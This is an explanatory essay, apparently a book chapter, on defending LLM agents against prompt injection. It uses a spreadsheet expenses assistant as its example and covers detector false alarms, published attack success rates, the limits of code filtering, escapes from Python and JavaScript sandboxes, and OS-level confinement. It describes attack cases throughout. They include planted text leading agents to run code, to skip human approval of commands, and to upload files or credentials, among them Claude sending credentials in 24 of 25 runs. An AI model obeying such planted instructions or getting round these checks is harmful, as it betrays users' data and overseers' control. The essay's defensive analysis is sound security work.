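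Detectors that judge meaning can catch rephrased attacks, but they also raise false alarms. For *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) assembled 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. The accuracy of existing detectors fell to around 60% on these sentences, not much better than guessing.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose ten cells in 100,000 contain an injection, and a detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless cells. The accounts department would have to check about 1,010 cells, and all but ten would be harmless. Staff would probably soon start approving them without reading them.

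*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The low success rates that researchers first published for these defences are therefore mainly of historical interest. Success rates against current products, with all their defences working together, are more useful.

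### Injection rates in 2026

Companies now publish some of these rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. OpenAI has relied heavily on training. It built a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections and used those attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers don't get a tool for writing attacks.

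TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two versions, Terra and Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests were the same, the failure rate between the two Sol models fell by about four-fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter, to 2.87%, for indirect ones. The indirect rate matters more for the expenses assistant, because its attackers are suppliers and its users are the company's own staff.

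Anthropic's measured rates of successful prompt injection vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company choosing a model for the expenses assistant would therefore learn little from a rate measured in a web browser.

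Additional safeguards can matter as much as the model. Without them, attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time in May 2026, according to VentureBeat, down from 50.7% with the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With the safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%. In the July results for Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

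These results are a serious argument for trained robustness. It works on free text, where a strict pattern is no use, and it has improved within months. It can also reinforce other defences, because an agent with few permissions is safer still if attackers rarely mislead it. Known harm has been limited so far, although Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported in August that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still ranked prompt injection as the greatest threat to applications built on language models. A company that lets employees read email already accepts that someone will occasionally fall for a fraudulent message, so it might reasonably accept a small risk from an assistant too.

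Training agents on more injection attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported in Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). A large collection may contain many versions of the same attack, so its size is a poor guide to how well it prepares a model for a new one. When OpenAI added a specially trained model to its Atlas browser in December 2025, it warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

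Even zero successful attacks against Opus 5 is compatible with some risk. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, independently of one another, a test of 129 scenarios would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and every attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

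1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

At GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate (*p* = 0.0287), the chance of at least one success is about 25% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 24th and reaches about 95% after 100. A supplier who can edit the expenses sheet could make 100 attempts in an afternoon.

The formula makes a strong assumption that attempts are independent, and published results show how misleading this can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates against an older Anthropic model after one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

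| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but greatly overestimates attackers' success at 100, probably because the average of 4.7% mixes easy targets with hard ones. Attackers soon succeed against the easy targets, so most of their later attempts are against targets where they rarely or never succeed. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern in the graphical interface. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed well before the 200th, but VentureBeat reported a success rate of 78.6% at that point, or 57.1% with safeguards. These rates are still far too high for an assistant that can reach a company's bank details.

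The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. A real attacker can change the text after each attempt and keep whatever seems to work. This is one reason results from a fixed set of attacks may not apply to a determined attacker.

An attacker can also try many companies once instead of one company many times. If a supplier sends the same invoice to 1,000 companies and each company's assistant has a 2.87% chance of following the instruction hidden in it, the attacker can expect about 29 successes, even if the outcomes aren't independent. The attack also doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection leak data without any action by the user.

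Repeated attempts also help the defender, because failures can leave traces. David C expects most attackers to need some practice, and recommends recording what the model reads and writes and which tools it tries to use. A burst of failed tool requests may then reveal an attack before it succeeds. For the expenses sheet, the company could also limit how often one supplier can change a cell, which would barely inconvenience honest suppliers.

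## Why model-written code cannot be escaped or filtered reliably

Suppose one of those attempts succeeds, and a supplier's sentence changes the code that the expenses assistant writes. The harness has the finished program but has not yet run it, so this is the last chance to clean any text. Cleaning looks more promising here than in the prompt because Python has a fixed grammar and a parser that follows exact rules.

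### A slot for data and a whole program

Escaping also needs a place in the program that holds only data. In MITRE's adding program, the programmer wrote the instructions and left a gap for numbers. Generated code has no such gap, because the model writes the whole program and the harness is supposed to run all of it. If the harness escaped the program, the code would become text, and the accounts department would receive Python instead of a total. Synode's templates would not help either, because the template for a generated program would consist entirely of a hole.

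Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models, has had trouble with both a data slot and a whole program. Its CSV agent closely resembles the expenses assistant: it answers questions about tables stored as comma-separated values, a plain-text spreadsheet format. To load a table, Flowise runs a short Python program that its developers wrote. Older versions pasted outside text into that program, so a crafted file could add code to it. OSV's *CVE-2026-69264*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, classes this as eval injection. GitLab recommends passing the file's encoded contents to Python as a value. Failing that, Flowise could check that the contents include only characters the encoding uses, or escape special characters. These are the standard repairs for a data slot, and they suit this one.

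The model then writes a second program to answer the user's question, and none of those repairs works on it. If the program is passed to Python as a value, Python will not run it. Checking its characters does not help, because legitimate and malicious programs use the same ones. Escaping those characters would stop both kinds of program from working.

*CWE-1426*, MITRE's catalogue entry for software that fails to check a generative model's output, notes that many prompt-injection flaws look like ordinary injections in which the hostile text arrives through a model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores a visitor's text and later puts it into a query.

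The comparison is right when the model only supplies a value for code that is already written. Microsoft (2026) found a flaw of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. In the demonstration, a user asked for hotels in a city, and the model passed the city's name to a search tool. The tool inserted the name between quotation marks in a line of Python and ran the line with `eval`. A city's name is data, so the tool could have compared it directly with each hotel's city, without `eval`.

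When the model writes the whole program, the closer precedent is running a program sent by a stranger, as web browsers do whenever they open a page containing JavaScript. The browser restricts the script so that it can't freely read the visitor's files. It doesn't escape the script, which would break the page, or check whether the author is honest. The comparison is slightly unfair because the model's code is usually what the user wanted, but the harness has to handle each program before establishing whether a stranger has influenced it.

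### The text inspected and the program that runs

The harness could still inspect the program and refuse to run it if it looked dangerous, for example by searching for the names of functions that open files or start other programs. Such denylists usually have gaps. Even a complete list could miss a dangerous call, because the check examines only the program's text, and a Python program can work out which function to call while it is running, without the function's name appearing in that text.

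Semantic Kernel's developers put a check in front of `eval`. It parsed the line of Python into a syntax tree, accepted only a single small function, and searched the tree for names on a denylist. The toolkit also removed Python's built-in functions before running the line, a measure that attackers can often get around. Microsoft's researchers bypassed these defences using dangerous names that the denylist had missed. With one prompt, they opened the calculator on the computer running the agent, a common harmless way to show that an attacker could have opened any program. Microsoft concluded that denylists are fragile in languages as flexible as Python, because the same operation can be written in so many ways.

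A permitted function can also do more than its name suggests. Flowise meant its CSV agent to use pandas, the standard Python library for tables, and had a denylist for dangerous code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69256* (2026) reports that pandas includes a function for loading saved objects, and that loading a malicious object can run code. The check covered only the call to the approved library, not the object that contained the dangerous instructions.

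Shell commands have a similar problem, because the shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks and replaces the names of variables with their values. A filter that examines the original command has to predict the result exactly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a check to recognise commands that only read information. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 1.0.93 misread some commands, and an attacker who could get text in front of the model could exploit this to run other code. The flaw scored 8.7 on the current version of CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs to 10. The security firm Adversa AI found inadequate command filters in ten of the eleven open-source agents it surveyed, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

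### Rice's theorem

A better inspector would ignore the names and work out what the program does. There is a mathematical limit to this, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any program *p*, let φ<sub>*p*</sub> be the function that *p* computes. It gives the program's output for each input, and has no value for inputs on which the program never finishes. Let *S* be a set containing some of the functions that programs can compute, but not all of them. Rice proved that the set

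{ *p* : φ<sub>*p*</sub> ∈ *S* }

is undecidable. This means that no procedure can take every possible program and always answer correctly, in a finite time, whether the function it computes belongs to *S*.

For the expenses assistant, *S* could contain only the function that takes any expenses sheet and returns the correct total. Some programs compute this function and others don't, so the theorem applies. No inspector can correctly sort all programs into those that always total the sheet properly and those that don't.

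Deleting a file is an effect, not an output, so this form of the theorem doesn't cover it, but a similar argument does. Suppose an inspector could always tell whether a program would delete a file. Take any program *P* that only does arithmetic, and write a longer program that runs *P* and then deletes a file. The longer program deletes the file if and only if *P* finishes. The inspector could therefore tell whether any such *P* will finish, but a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 rules this out.

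Under the theorem, no inspector can be right about every program, but an inspector can be right about a great many. For example, anyone who knows Python can see that a two-line program to add a column deletes nothing. An inspector can also avoid ever accepting a dangerous program by accepting only those it can prove safe, though it then has to refuse some harmless ones. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `import`, are decidable and usually easy to answer.

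The proof also assumes unlimited time and memory. If the harness stops every program after ten seconds, it can test whether a program deletes a file within that time by running it. The test would have to run somewhere the deletion didn't matter, and the program might behave differently on another day or with other files, so the harness would be relying more on confinement than on inspection.

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect filter for ordinary Python, however careful the programmer, but it is probably not why most filters fail in practice. The flaws in Semantic Kernel and Flowise came from gaps in a list, and a more careful programmer could have closed those particular gaps. The theorem applies equally to a second language model that reviews the code. That model may well notice things that a list of names would miss, but it has to read text that a stranger may have influenced, so it is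 also exposed to prompt injection.

Knowing exactly what a program does would not be enough to decide whether a supplier's extra 10% belongs in the total, because the code contains neither the contract nor the user's wishes.

### Accepting a small language

Inspection works much better when the harness turns the problem around and accepts only programs in a language small enough to understand completely. The expenses assistant could have the model write formulas like this one, which totals the amounts for November:

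```
sum(amount, month == 11)
```

1. Python's parser turns the formula into a syntax tree without running it.
2. The harness goes through the tree and checks every part against an allowlist of calls, names, comparisons and numbers. The only function it accepts is `sum`, and the only other names it accepts are those of columns in the spreadsheet.
3. If it finds anything else, it refuses the whole formula and reports an error.
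4. If the formula passes, the harness's own code calculates the answer from the tree that it has just checked. It never gives the text to `eval`.

This deals with both obstacles. The harness calculates from the same tree it inspected, so no second interpreter can read the formula differently. The language has no loops and no way to define new functions, so every formula finishes. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns languages that can express every possible computation. A supplier's sentence could still make the model total the wrong month, but no formula in this language can delete a file or send an email.

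Semantic Kernel's developers made a similar change. Their old check had also parsed the code first, so parsing alone was not enough. The repaired version, 1.39.4 of the Python package, permits only certain kinds of syntax-tree node, such as comparisons, arithmetic and literal values, and only certain function calls. The only name the code can use on its own is the one for the record being examined. Microsoft also kept a denylist of dangerous attributes. This is still a check on text, but it has something in common with capability restriction because much of its strength comes from limiting what the code can express.

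The small language has to stay small, but users will soon want a chart, and then a comparison with last year's file. Each request adds another function to the allowlist, and the pandas flaw shows that each function needs checking for everything it can do. The builder of a spreadsheet assistant might reasonably stop at twenty functions and refuse other requests. A coding agent can't be limited this way because its job includes running test suites and installing other people's software, which no small language covers.

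### What developers changed after published flaws

Vanna, a text-to-SQL library among MITRE's examples of prompt injection, uses a model to write a query and then to write Python that charts the results. The library runs this Python with `exec`. JFrog, the security company that reported the flaw, traced it in *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024). The prompt for the chart contained both the user's question and the SQL, so either could carry an attacker's instructions to the model.

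A reply that was not valid SQL produced a database error, which made the attack somewhat harder. But a valid query can contain an English sentence as quoted text. The database treated that sentence as data, and the next step put it back into a prompt. Vanna also passed the generated Python through a function with "sanitize" in its name before running it, but the attack still worked.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 8.1. Another researcher found the flaw independently, and the duplicate record, OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), rates it 9.8 and identifies the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. Neither record lists a fix from the vendor. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection Flaw* (2024) reported that Vanna's maintainer published a hardening guide warning users about the chart feature. The guide leaves developers who use the library to sanitise text or restrict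 the code's capabilities themselves, and the experience with growl's users suggests that many would not.

Langflow, another tool for building agents, had a simpler flaw in its own CSV agent. Its developers had permanently switched on the `allow_dangerous_code` setting, which gave the model a tool for running Python on the server. Anyone able to send the agent a prompt could use that tool to run any command. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and records that version 1.8.0 fixed it. The advisory text in Corgea's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* recommends switching the setting off by default or removing it. This would restrict what the agent can do, so nobody would need to judge whether its code is safe, but the agent could no longer write Python to analyse a table unless someone turned the tool back on.

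Flowise relied on inspection for longer. In April 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) reported that attackers could run code through the CSV agent without logging in, and attributed this to a lack of proper sandboxing. Two days later, a researcher reported another flaw in the same part of the software, according to the timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, lists this second flaw with a severity of 9.5.

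The attack on Flowise is almost the same as the one on the expenses assistant, except that the attacker types into the chat instead of a cell. A prompt injection makes the model write a malicious Python script, which gets past Flowise's denylist and runs outside any sandbox with all the permissions of the account that runs the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) confirms that this attack needed no login either.

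Flowise fixed the second flaw in version 3.1.3. According to *CVE-2026-70477*, by the security firm SecureLayer7, the new check rejects any generated code that contains an import statement, which Python programs use to load additional modules. SecureLayer7 describes this as a narrow kind of allowlist, though it seems closer to a very short denylist, since it forbids one construct and permits the rest. The new check is probably an improvement, because one broad ban is easier to maintain than a long list of function names. But Flowise again repaired the text check, although the April advisory had blamed a missing sandbox.

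The clearest example of removing a capability is Microsoft's repair of a second critical flaw in Semantic Kernel. The generated code already ran in a cloud sandbox with its own files, but a developer had accidentally made a helper function available to the model as a tool. The function could copy files from the sandbox to anywhere on the computer running the agent. An attacker could therefore have the model write a malicious program in the sandbox, where it was harmless, and copy it to a folder from which the computer would later run it. A function that copied files into the sandbox could similarly expose passwords and keys.

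The developers removed the copying function from the model's list of tools in version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition. Microsoft says this one change breaks the whole attack. The model can't request the copy, however an attacker words the prompt. The developers also added an allowlist of folders, which protects programs that call the function themselves.

Some harnesses have let the model switch off their safety checks, because the checks depended on a value that the model supplied. MoviePilot, a program for managing film collections, has a tool that runs shell commands and a denylist of dangerous ones. According to an October 2026 record filed under MITRE's entry for prompt injection, text in a web page or search result could cause the model to mark a dangerous command as confirmed, which would bypass the denylist. The record rates the flaw 8.7 and lists no fixed version. In a set of agent tools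 from Amazon, a person was supposed to approve Python code before it ran, but a crafted prompt could make the model pass a setting that skipped the approval. That flaw scored 9.2, and Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5.

MITRE's advice on model output fits these cases better than its advice on prompts. MITRE warns that developers may rely heavily on input filtering and the model's training, and overestimate how well these work. For software that feeds a model's output directly into an interpreter, it tells analysts to use its ordinary category for code injection, where Flowise's and Langflow's flaws now appear. Its first advice to engineers designing a system is to assume that the output cannot be trusted and have it operate in an "untrusted or non-privileged space". The entry, whose title is about validating output, also recommends using external software to monitor the output.

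Suppose the expenses assistant's sandbox held only a copy of the spreadsheet. If a sentence from a supplier led the model to write a program that deleted everything it could find, the company would lose only the copy.

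## Removing functions inside a language and confining the whole process

A sandbox that holds only a copy of the spreadsheet protects the company if the generated program can't reach anything else. Developers have tried to prevent that access in two ways, with very different results, and "withholding the dangerous functions" describes both. One is to run the program in an ordinary interpreter after removing certain functions from the language, such as the one that opens files. The other is to leave the language alone and have the operating system limit the whole process, which is the running program together with its memory and permissions.

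### Names and objects

Nearly everything in a running Python or JavaScript program is an object in memory, including its numbers, lists, functions and error messages. A name such as `open` is a label for one of these objects, and objects also link to each other. For example, a list links to its items, and most objects link to a description of their own type. Debuggers and many libraries depend on following these links.

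Suppose the expenses program starts with two names, `amounts` and `open`, and the developer deletes `open` so that the program can't open files:

```
NAMES                OBJECTS

amounts  -------->   [ A ]
                       |
                       v
                     [ B ]  -------->  [ function that opens files ]

^
open     - - - - - -  deleted  - - - - - - - - - - -+
```

The developer has removed one arrow. The function stays in memory because the interpreter and its libraries still need it. The program can still reach it from `amounts` through A and B.

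A program can reach every object it can name at the start, every object those link to, and so on. Deleting a function's name protects the function only if no other path leads to it. The developer has to find and cut every path, because an attacker needs only one. The set of reachable objects also keeps changing, since the program creates objects as it runs, each library brings more, and a new version of the language can add links that nobody had to consider before.

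A function outside *R* can still cause trouble. B might never return the function that opens files, but might call it while doing another job and include part of a file in its output. The program would then have read from a file without having a reference to the forbidden function. The pandas flaw in Flowise was of this general kind.

### rexec and pysandbox

Python once had an official module, `rexec`, for running untrusted code. *Restricted Execution*, in the Python documentation, compares it to a "padded cell" in which trusted code controls what the untrusted code may use. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used `rexec` to run small Python programs from web pages.

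The Python documentation for *rexec* lists only three built-in functions that the module withheld, including `open`, on the grounds that "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless". The module used an allowlist of 18 for imported modules. Its replacement for `open` blocked writing but allowed code to read any file on the computer unless the developer supplied a stricter version. The default settings were therefore too permissive for untrusted code, even if that code never escaped the restrictions.

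People found ways to escape `rexec`. When one method reached the core developers' mailing list in August 2002, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2002), replied in *Security hole in rexec?* that the flaw was already known and that his advice was "the same as always: don't trust rexec". Another developer complained that the public documentation still presented the module as safe. Python 2.3 disabled `rexec` the following year, with a notice about "known and not readily fixable security holes", and Python 3 removed it.

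Years later, van Rossum (2009) asked the mailing list why `rexec` had failed, because a programmer called Tav wanted to revive the idea. Benjamin Peterson, another Python developer, blamed new-style classes, a redesign of Python's type system that added links `rexec` was not designed to restrict. Tav believed that six lines of code would close the remaining holes. Peterson doubted that anyone could keep such a patch complete as Python evolved, and preferred a design in which a separate process checks every request to the operating system.

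Van Rossum was willing to let Tav try, because Tav's code would run on App Engine, Google's hosting service, inside Google's outer sandbox. If somebody escaped from Tav's sandbox, the outer one would limit the damage, and van Rossum said that nobody had broken through the outer sandbox in the nine months since its release. Stinner (2013) recalls in *The pysandbox project is broken* that Tav challenged Python's core developers to break his sandbox, and they quickly did.

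Victor Stinner thought the idea was still worth pursuing, and built pysandbox by adding protections to it. He released version 1.0 in June 2010. The first escape came three months later, a second just after he had fixed the first, and more after another seven months. In autumn 2013 the organisers of a security challenge made pysandbox a target, and contestants found two holes in less than a day. One hole relied on a function that, like B in the diagram, was unrelated to opening files but could reveal their contents.

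In November 2013, after three years' work, Stinner declared pysandbox "broken by design", as other developers had already told him. Python gave programs too many ways to inspect their surroundings, and a single bug anywhere in the interpreter could compromise the whole sandbox. Each fix also restricted legitimate programs. By the end, sandboxed code couldn't even delete an entry from a dictionary, and Stinner thought pysandbox impractical for anything harder than `1+(2*3)`. Several companies had asked him about using it in their web applications. He advised running the entire Python process inside an external sandbox.

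A developer named Jon Ribbens tried again in April 2016. He combined this design with an inspection of the program's syntax tree before running it, the kind of filter that agent toolkits later adopted. Stinner (2016) posted an escape in *Challenge* four days after Ribbens invited people to break his sandbox. Stinner had expected to search for a bug in the interpreter's C code, but it was simpler to use the modules that Ribbens allowed. They still ran in the trusted part of Python, so a program could use one of them to reach what the restrictions had hidden. Stinner could suggest blocking the function he had used, but he expected other people to find other routes eventually. He wrote that limiting memory and access to files "is the job of the operating system".

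### vm2

JavaScript developers tried the same approach on a much larger scale. Patrik Simek started vm2 in about 2014 to run untrusted JavaScript in Node.js, inside the same process as the application that used the result. vm2 keeps the paths between the untrusted code and the application but places a proxy, or stand-in object, at each crossing to control what passes through. Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* reports that over 200,000 projects on GitHub used the library by 2023 and that essentially two people maintained it.

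On 23 May 2023 SeungHyun Lee of the KAIST Hacking Lab reported an escape from vm2. In *Discontinued*, the public thread on the project's end, the second maintainer wrote that the escape could not be fixed "without changing the whole sandboxing strategy". Simek added that Node had become too complex for vm2 to keep up with, and that this was not an isolated problem. Some users in the thread hoped to keep vm2 by deleting one more object or rejecting programs that contained certain words, but others replied that an attacker would have many alternatives.

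Simek recommended moving to isolated-vm, which gives the untrusted code a separate heap, the area of memory that holds its objects. Ordinary links between objects can't cross from one heap to another, so the untrusted code starts with its own set of objects instead of a guarded part of the application's.

Simek revived vm2 in late October 2025, according to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. NVD's *CVE-2023-37466* records that the first revived version, 3.10.0, patched an escape the project had left open in 2023, so at least one of the old flaws could be fixed. But in January 2026 researchers disclosed a new escape, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, which was possible because vm2 filtered the input to one function but not to a closely related one. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (May 2026) records another complete escape of the same severity, which worked only on Node 25. As with `rexec`, a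 new version of the surrounding software had opened a way around an old restriction.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists more than 40 vm2 flaws for 2026. That number slightly overstates the danger, since some flaws only crash the application or leak information and others need a permissive configuration, and it partly reflects how hard people have been looking. The pattern is more worrying than the number, because several entries describe ways around an earlier fix. Others involve modules that vm2 had wrapped so that untrusted code couldn't alter them. The modules' functions still ran with all the powers of the application's process, so untrusted code could do damage just by calling them.

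Ambient authority is the power that code has merely by running in a particular process. A Node process can normally read any file its user can read, and vm2 tries to stop untrusted code from using that access, though the process still has it. vm2's maintainers warn in its current documentation that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future". They still consider vm2 suitable for plug-ins by vetted authors, with other layers of protection around it. For code from completely untrusted sources, they strongly recommend stronger isolation, such as a container or a virtual machine. Code that a supplier's sentence may have influenced counts as completely untrusted.

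### Confinement from outside the program

A process can do arithmetic and rearrange its own memory without help. To open a file, connect to a network or start another program, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code can reach these operations through many different chains of objects, but every chain ends in the same few system calls. A rule enforced in the kernel therefore covers every chain, including those nobody has discovered yet.

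There are several ways to place such a boundary:

| Boundary | What it withholds | What the operator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules for one process | Files, network connections and system calls outside the rules | The computer's kernel, and the software that sets the rules |
| Container | The computer's other files and processes, and its network unless the operator connects it | The same kernel, which all the containers share |
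| Virtual machine | The computer's own kernel, because the program gets another one | The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, and any folders shared with it |
| WebAssembly | Everything outside one block of memory | The WebAssembly runtime, and each function supplied from outside |

On Linux, the bubblewrap tool can limit a process's view of the file system to chosen folders, and a kernel feature called seccomp can block whole categories of system calls. macOS has a comparable framework, Seatbelt. These tools start quickly and need no separate copy of the operating system, so they suit an agent that runs hundreds of short commands on a laptop.

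A container packages a program with its own files and gives it a separate view of the computer, but its system calls normally go to the same kernel that other programs on the machine use. gVisor, a container system from Google, reduces this exposure by putting a second, smaller kernel between the container and the shared one. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so a program that takes complete control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory than containers.

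WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, originally for browsers, and developers can compile the entire Python interpreter to it. The runtime often shares a process with the application, as in the first design, but a WebAssembly program starts with no way to open a file or follow a reference to the application's objects. The developer has to supply a function for each thing the program may do outside its own memory, so nobody has to find and remove dangerous functions. Some interpreters built for agents also start with no outside access, and they track where data came from.

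### The expenses script in a sandbox

In response to a request for a total, the assistant might write this program:

```
import csv

with open("expenses.csv") as sheet:
    rows = csv.DictReader(sheet)
    print(sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in rows))
```

It needs very little, so the harness can run it under very strict rules:

```
read:     expenses.csv and Python's own files
write:    nothing
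network:  none
time:     10 seconds
```

1. Before any generated code runs, the harness copies the spreadsheet into an empty folder and starts a process under these rules.
2. Python loads the program and asks the kernel to open `expenses.csv`. The rules allow this.
3. The program adds up the column and prints the total, which the harness collects.
4. The harness ends the process and deletes the folder.

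If a sentence in the sheet leads the model to add code that searches the computer for passwords and sends them to an outside address, the kernel blocks both requests and the program gets an error. This works without anyone inspecting the code beforehand, however well the model disguises the search. Python also keeps all of its functions, whereas pysandbox users couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary. The accounts department can therefore ask for medians, charts or anything else that needs only this file.

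The program can still print a wrong total. It can also read every row of the sheet, so one supplier's sentence could make it print another supplier's prices. The harness would put that output into the next prompt. If the model also has an email tool that runs outside the sandbox, it could then send the prices outside the company, because the sandbox confines only the generated program and not the rest of the agent.

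### Sandbox defaults in coding agents

Coding agents need more access than the expenses assistant, since they edit whole projects and run other people's tools. OpenAI's Codex still comes fairly close to the strict rules. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's own computer have no network access by default and can write only in the current workspace (the project's folder and some temporary ones). Even there, the project's version history and Codex's own settings are read-only. OpenAI's *Sandbox* adds that this protection applies automatically in the default mode and also covers any program a command starts, such as a test runner.

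When Codex runs in the cloud, OpenAI uses a container and divides the work into two phases. The setup phase has access to the network and to any passwords or keys the project needs. Before the agent begins, the system removes those secrets and, unless the customer has chosen otherwise, disconnects the network. An injected instruction may still persuade the model to look for those secrets, but they are no longer in the container. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company follows similar rules itself. Its configuration permits only the sandboxed modes, and its engineers need approval for unfamiliar network destinations.

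Anthropic's Claude Code can use the same kinds of operating-system rules, but according to Anthropic's current guide to the feature, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Until then, Claude Code relies mainly on asking the user to approve commands. Once it is on, commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added, and a connection to a new internet domain needs approval. The sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude Code's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules, as do local add-on programs. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the guide, a sandboxed command can by default read nearly the whole computer.

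Restricting network access is essential when an agent has wide permission to read files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with network access could send out private keys, while one with free access to files could alter the system to gain network access. A sandbox that restricts only file access or only network access may therefore fail to protect either.

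Anthropic's other products have stronger boundaries from the start. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, claude.ai runs generated code in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic reasons that programmers can usually judge a shell command before approving it, but the typical Cowork user can't.

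However, Anthropic's figures cast some doubt on approval as a safeguard, even when the users are programmers. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. When Anthropic used the sandbox, it cut the number of requests by 84%. This measures convenience, and safety only indirectly, because someone who sees six requests a day may read them more carefully than someone who sees forty. Neither company has published a comparison of how much damage hijacked agents do with and without a sandbox.

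In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise in which a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Training against prompt injection helped little, because the instruction came from the user and so looked legitimate. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it. The expenses sheet could read only one file and had no network access, so it would have passed the same test whatever the model did.

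### How sandboxes fail

Process sandboxes have bugs too, so trusting a kernel more than `rexec` needs a reason. Stinner counted over 126,000 lines of C in just two folders of Python's source, and a mistake in any of them might have let code escape pysandbox. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, so by amount of code alone, a process sandbox looks less safe than one inside the language.

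But pysandbox ran on the same kernel, so its users had to trust both. The comparison is really between these lists:

- **Restrictions inside the language:** the kernel, the whole interpreter, every library available to the untrusted code, and the restrictions themselves.
- **A process sandbox:** the kernel and the software that sets its rules.
- **A virtual machine:** the hypervisor and the parts of the real computer that it depends on.

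When the boundary is outside the process, it no longer depends on the interpreter and its libraries being free of bugs. An attacker who uses a bug in Python to take over the process completely still can't reach any more files than before. Much of the kernel is also hard to reach from inside the sandbox. A program can approach it only through a few hundred system calls, many of which seccomp can block, whereas nobody could say how many routes led through Python's objects to the removed functions.

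Process sandboxes and ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so one serious kernel bug could let a program out of any of them. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a virtual machine to anyone whose security policy requires a separate kernel. A process sandbox is probably enough for an assistant that totals one company's expenses, but a service that runs thousands of strangers' programs side by side has more reason to use virtual machines.

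Anthropic reports that widely used components such as gVisor, seccomp and hypervisors have been more dependable than its own additions. A proxy it wrote to control network traffic failed. This is a vendor's account of its own products, but it is more credible because it includes several embarrassing failures. Three of the flaws reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 let a project's files run code while Claude Code was starting, before the user had said whether to trust the project.

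The proxy failed because it allowed traffic to the address of Anthropic's service, which Cowork has to contact to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account, even though every part of the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now describes an entry on a list of approved addresses as a capability grant, because it lets the program do everything the address can be used for. The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

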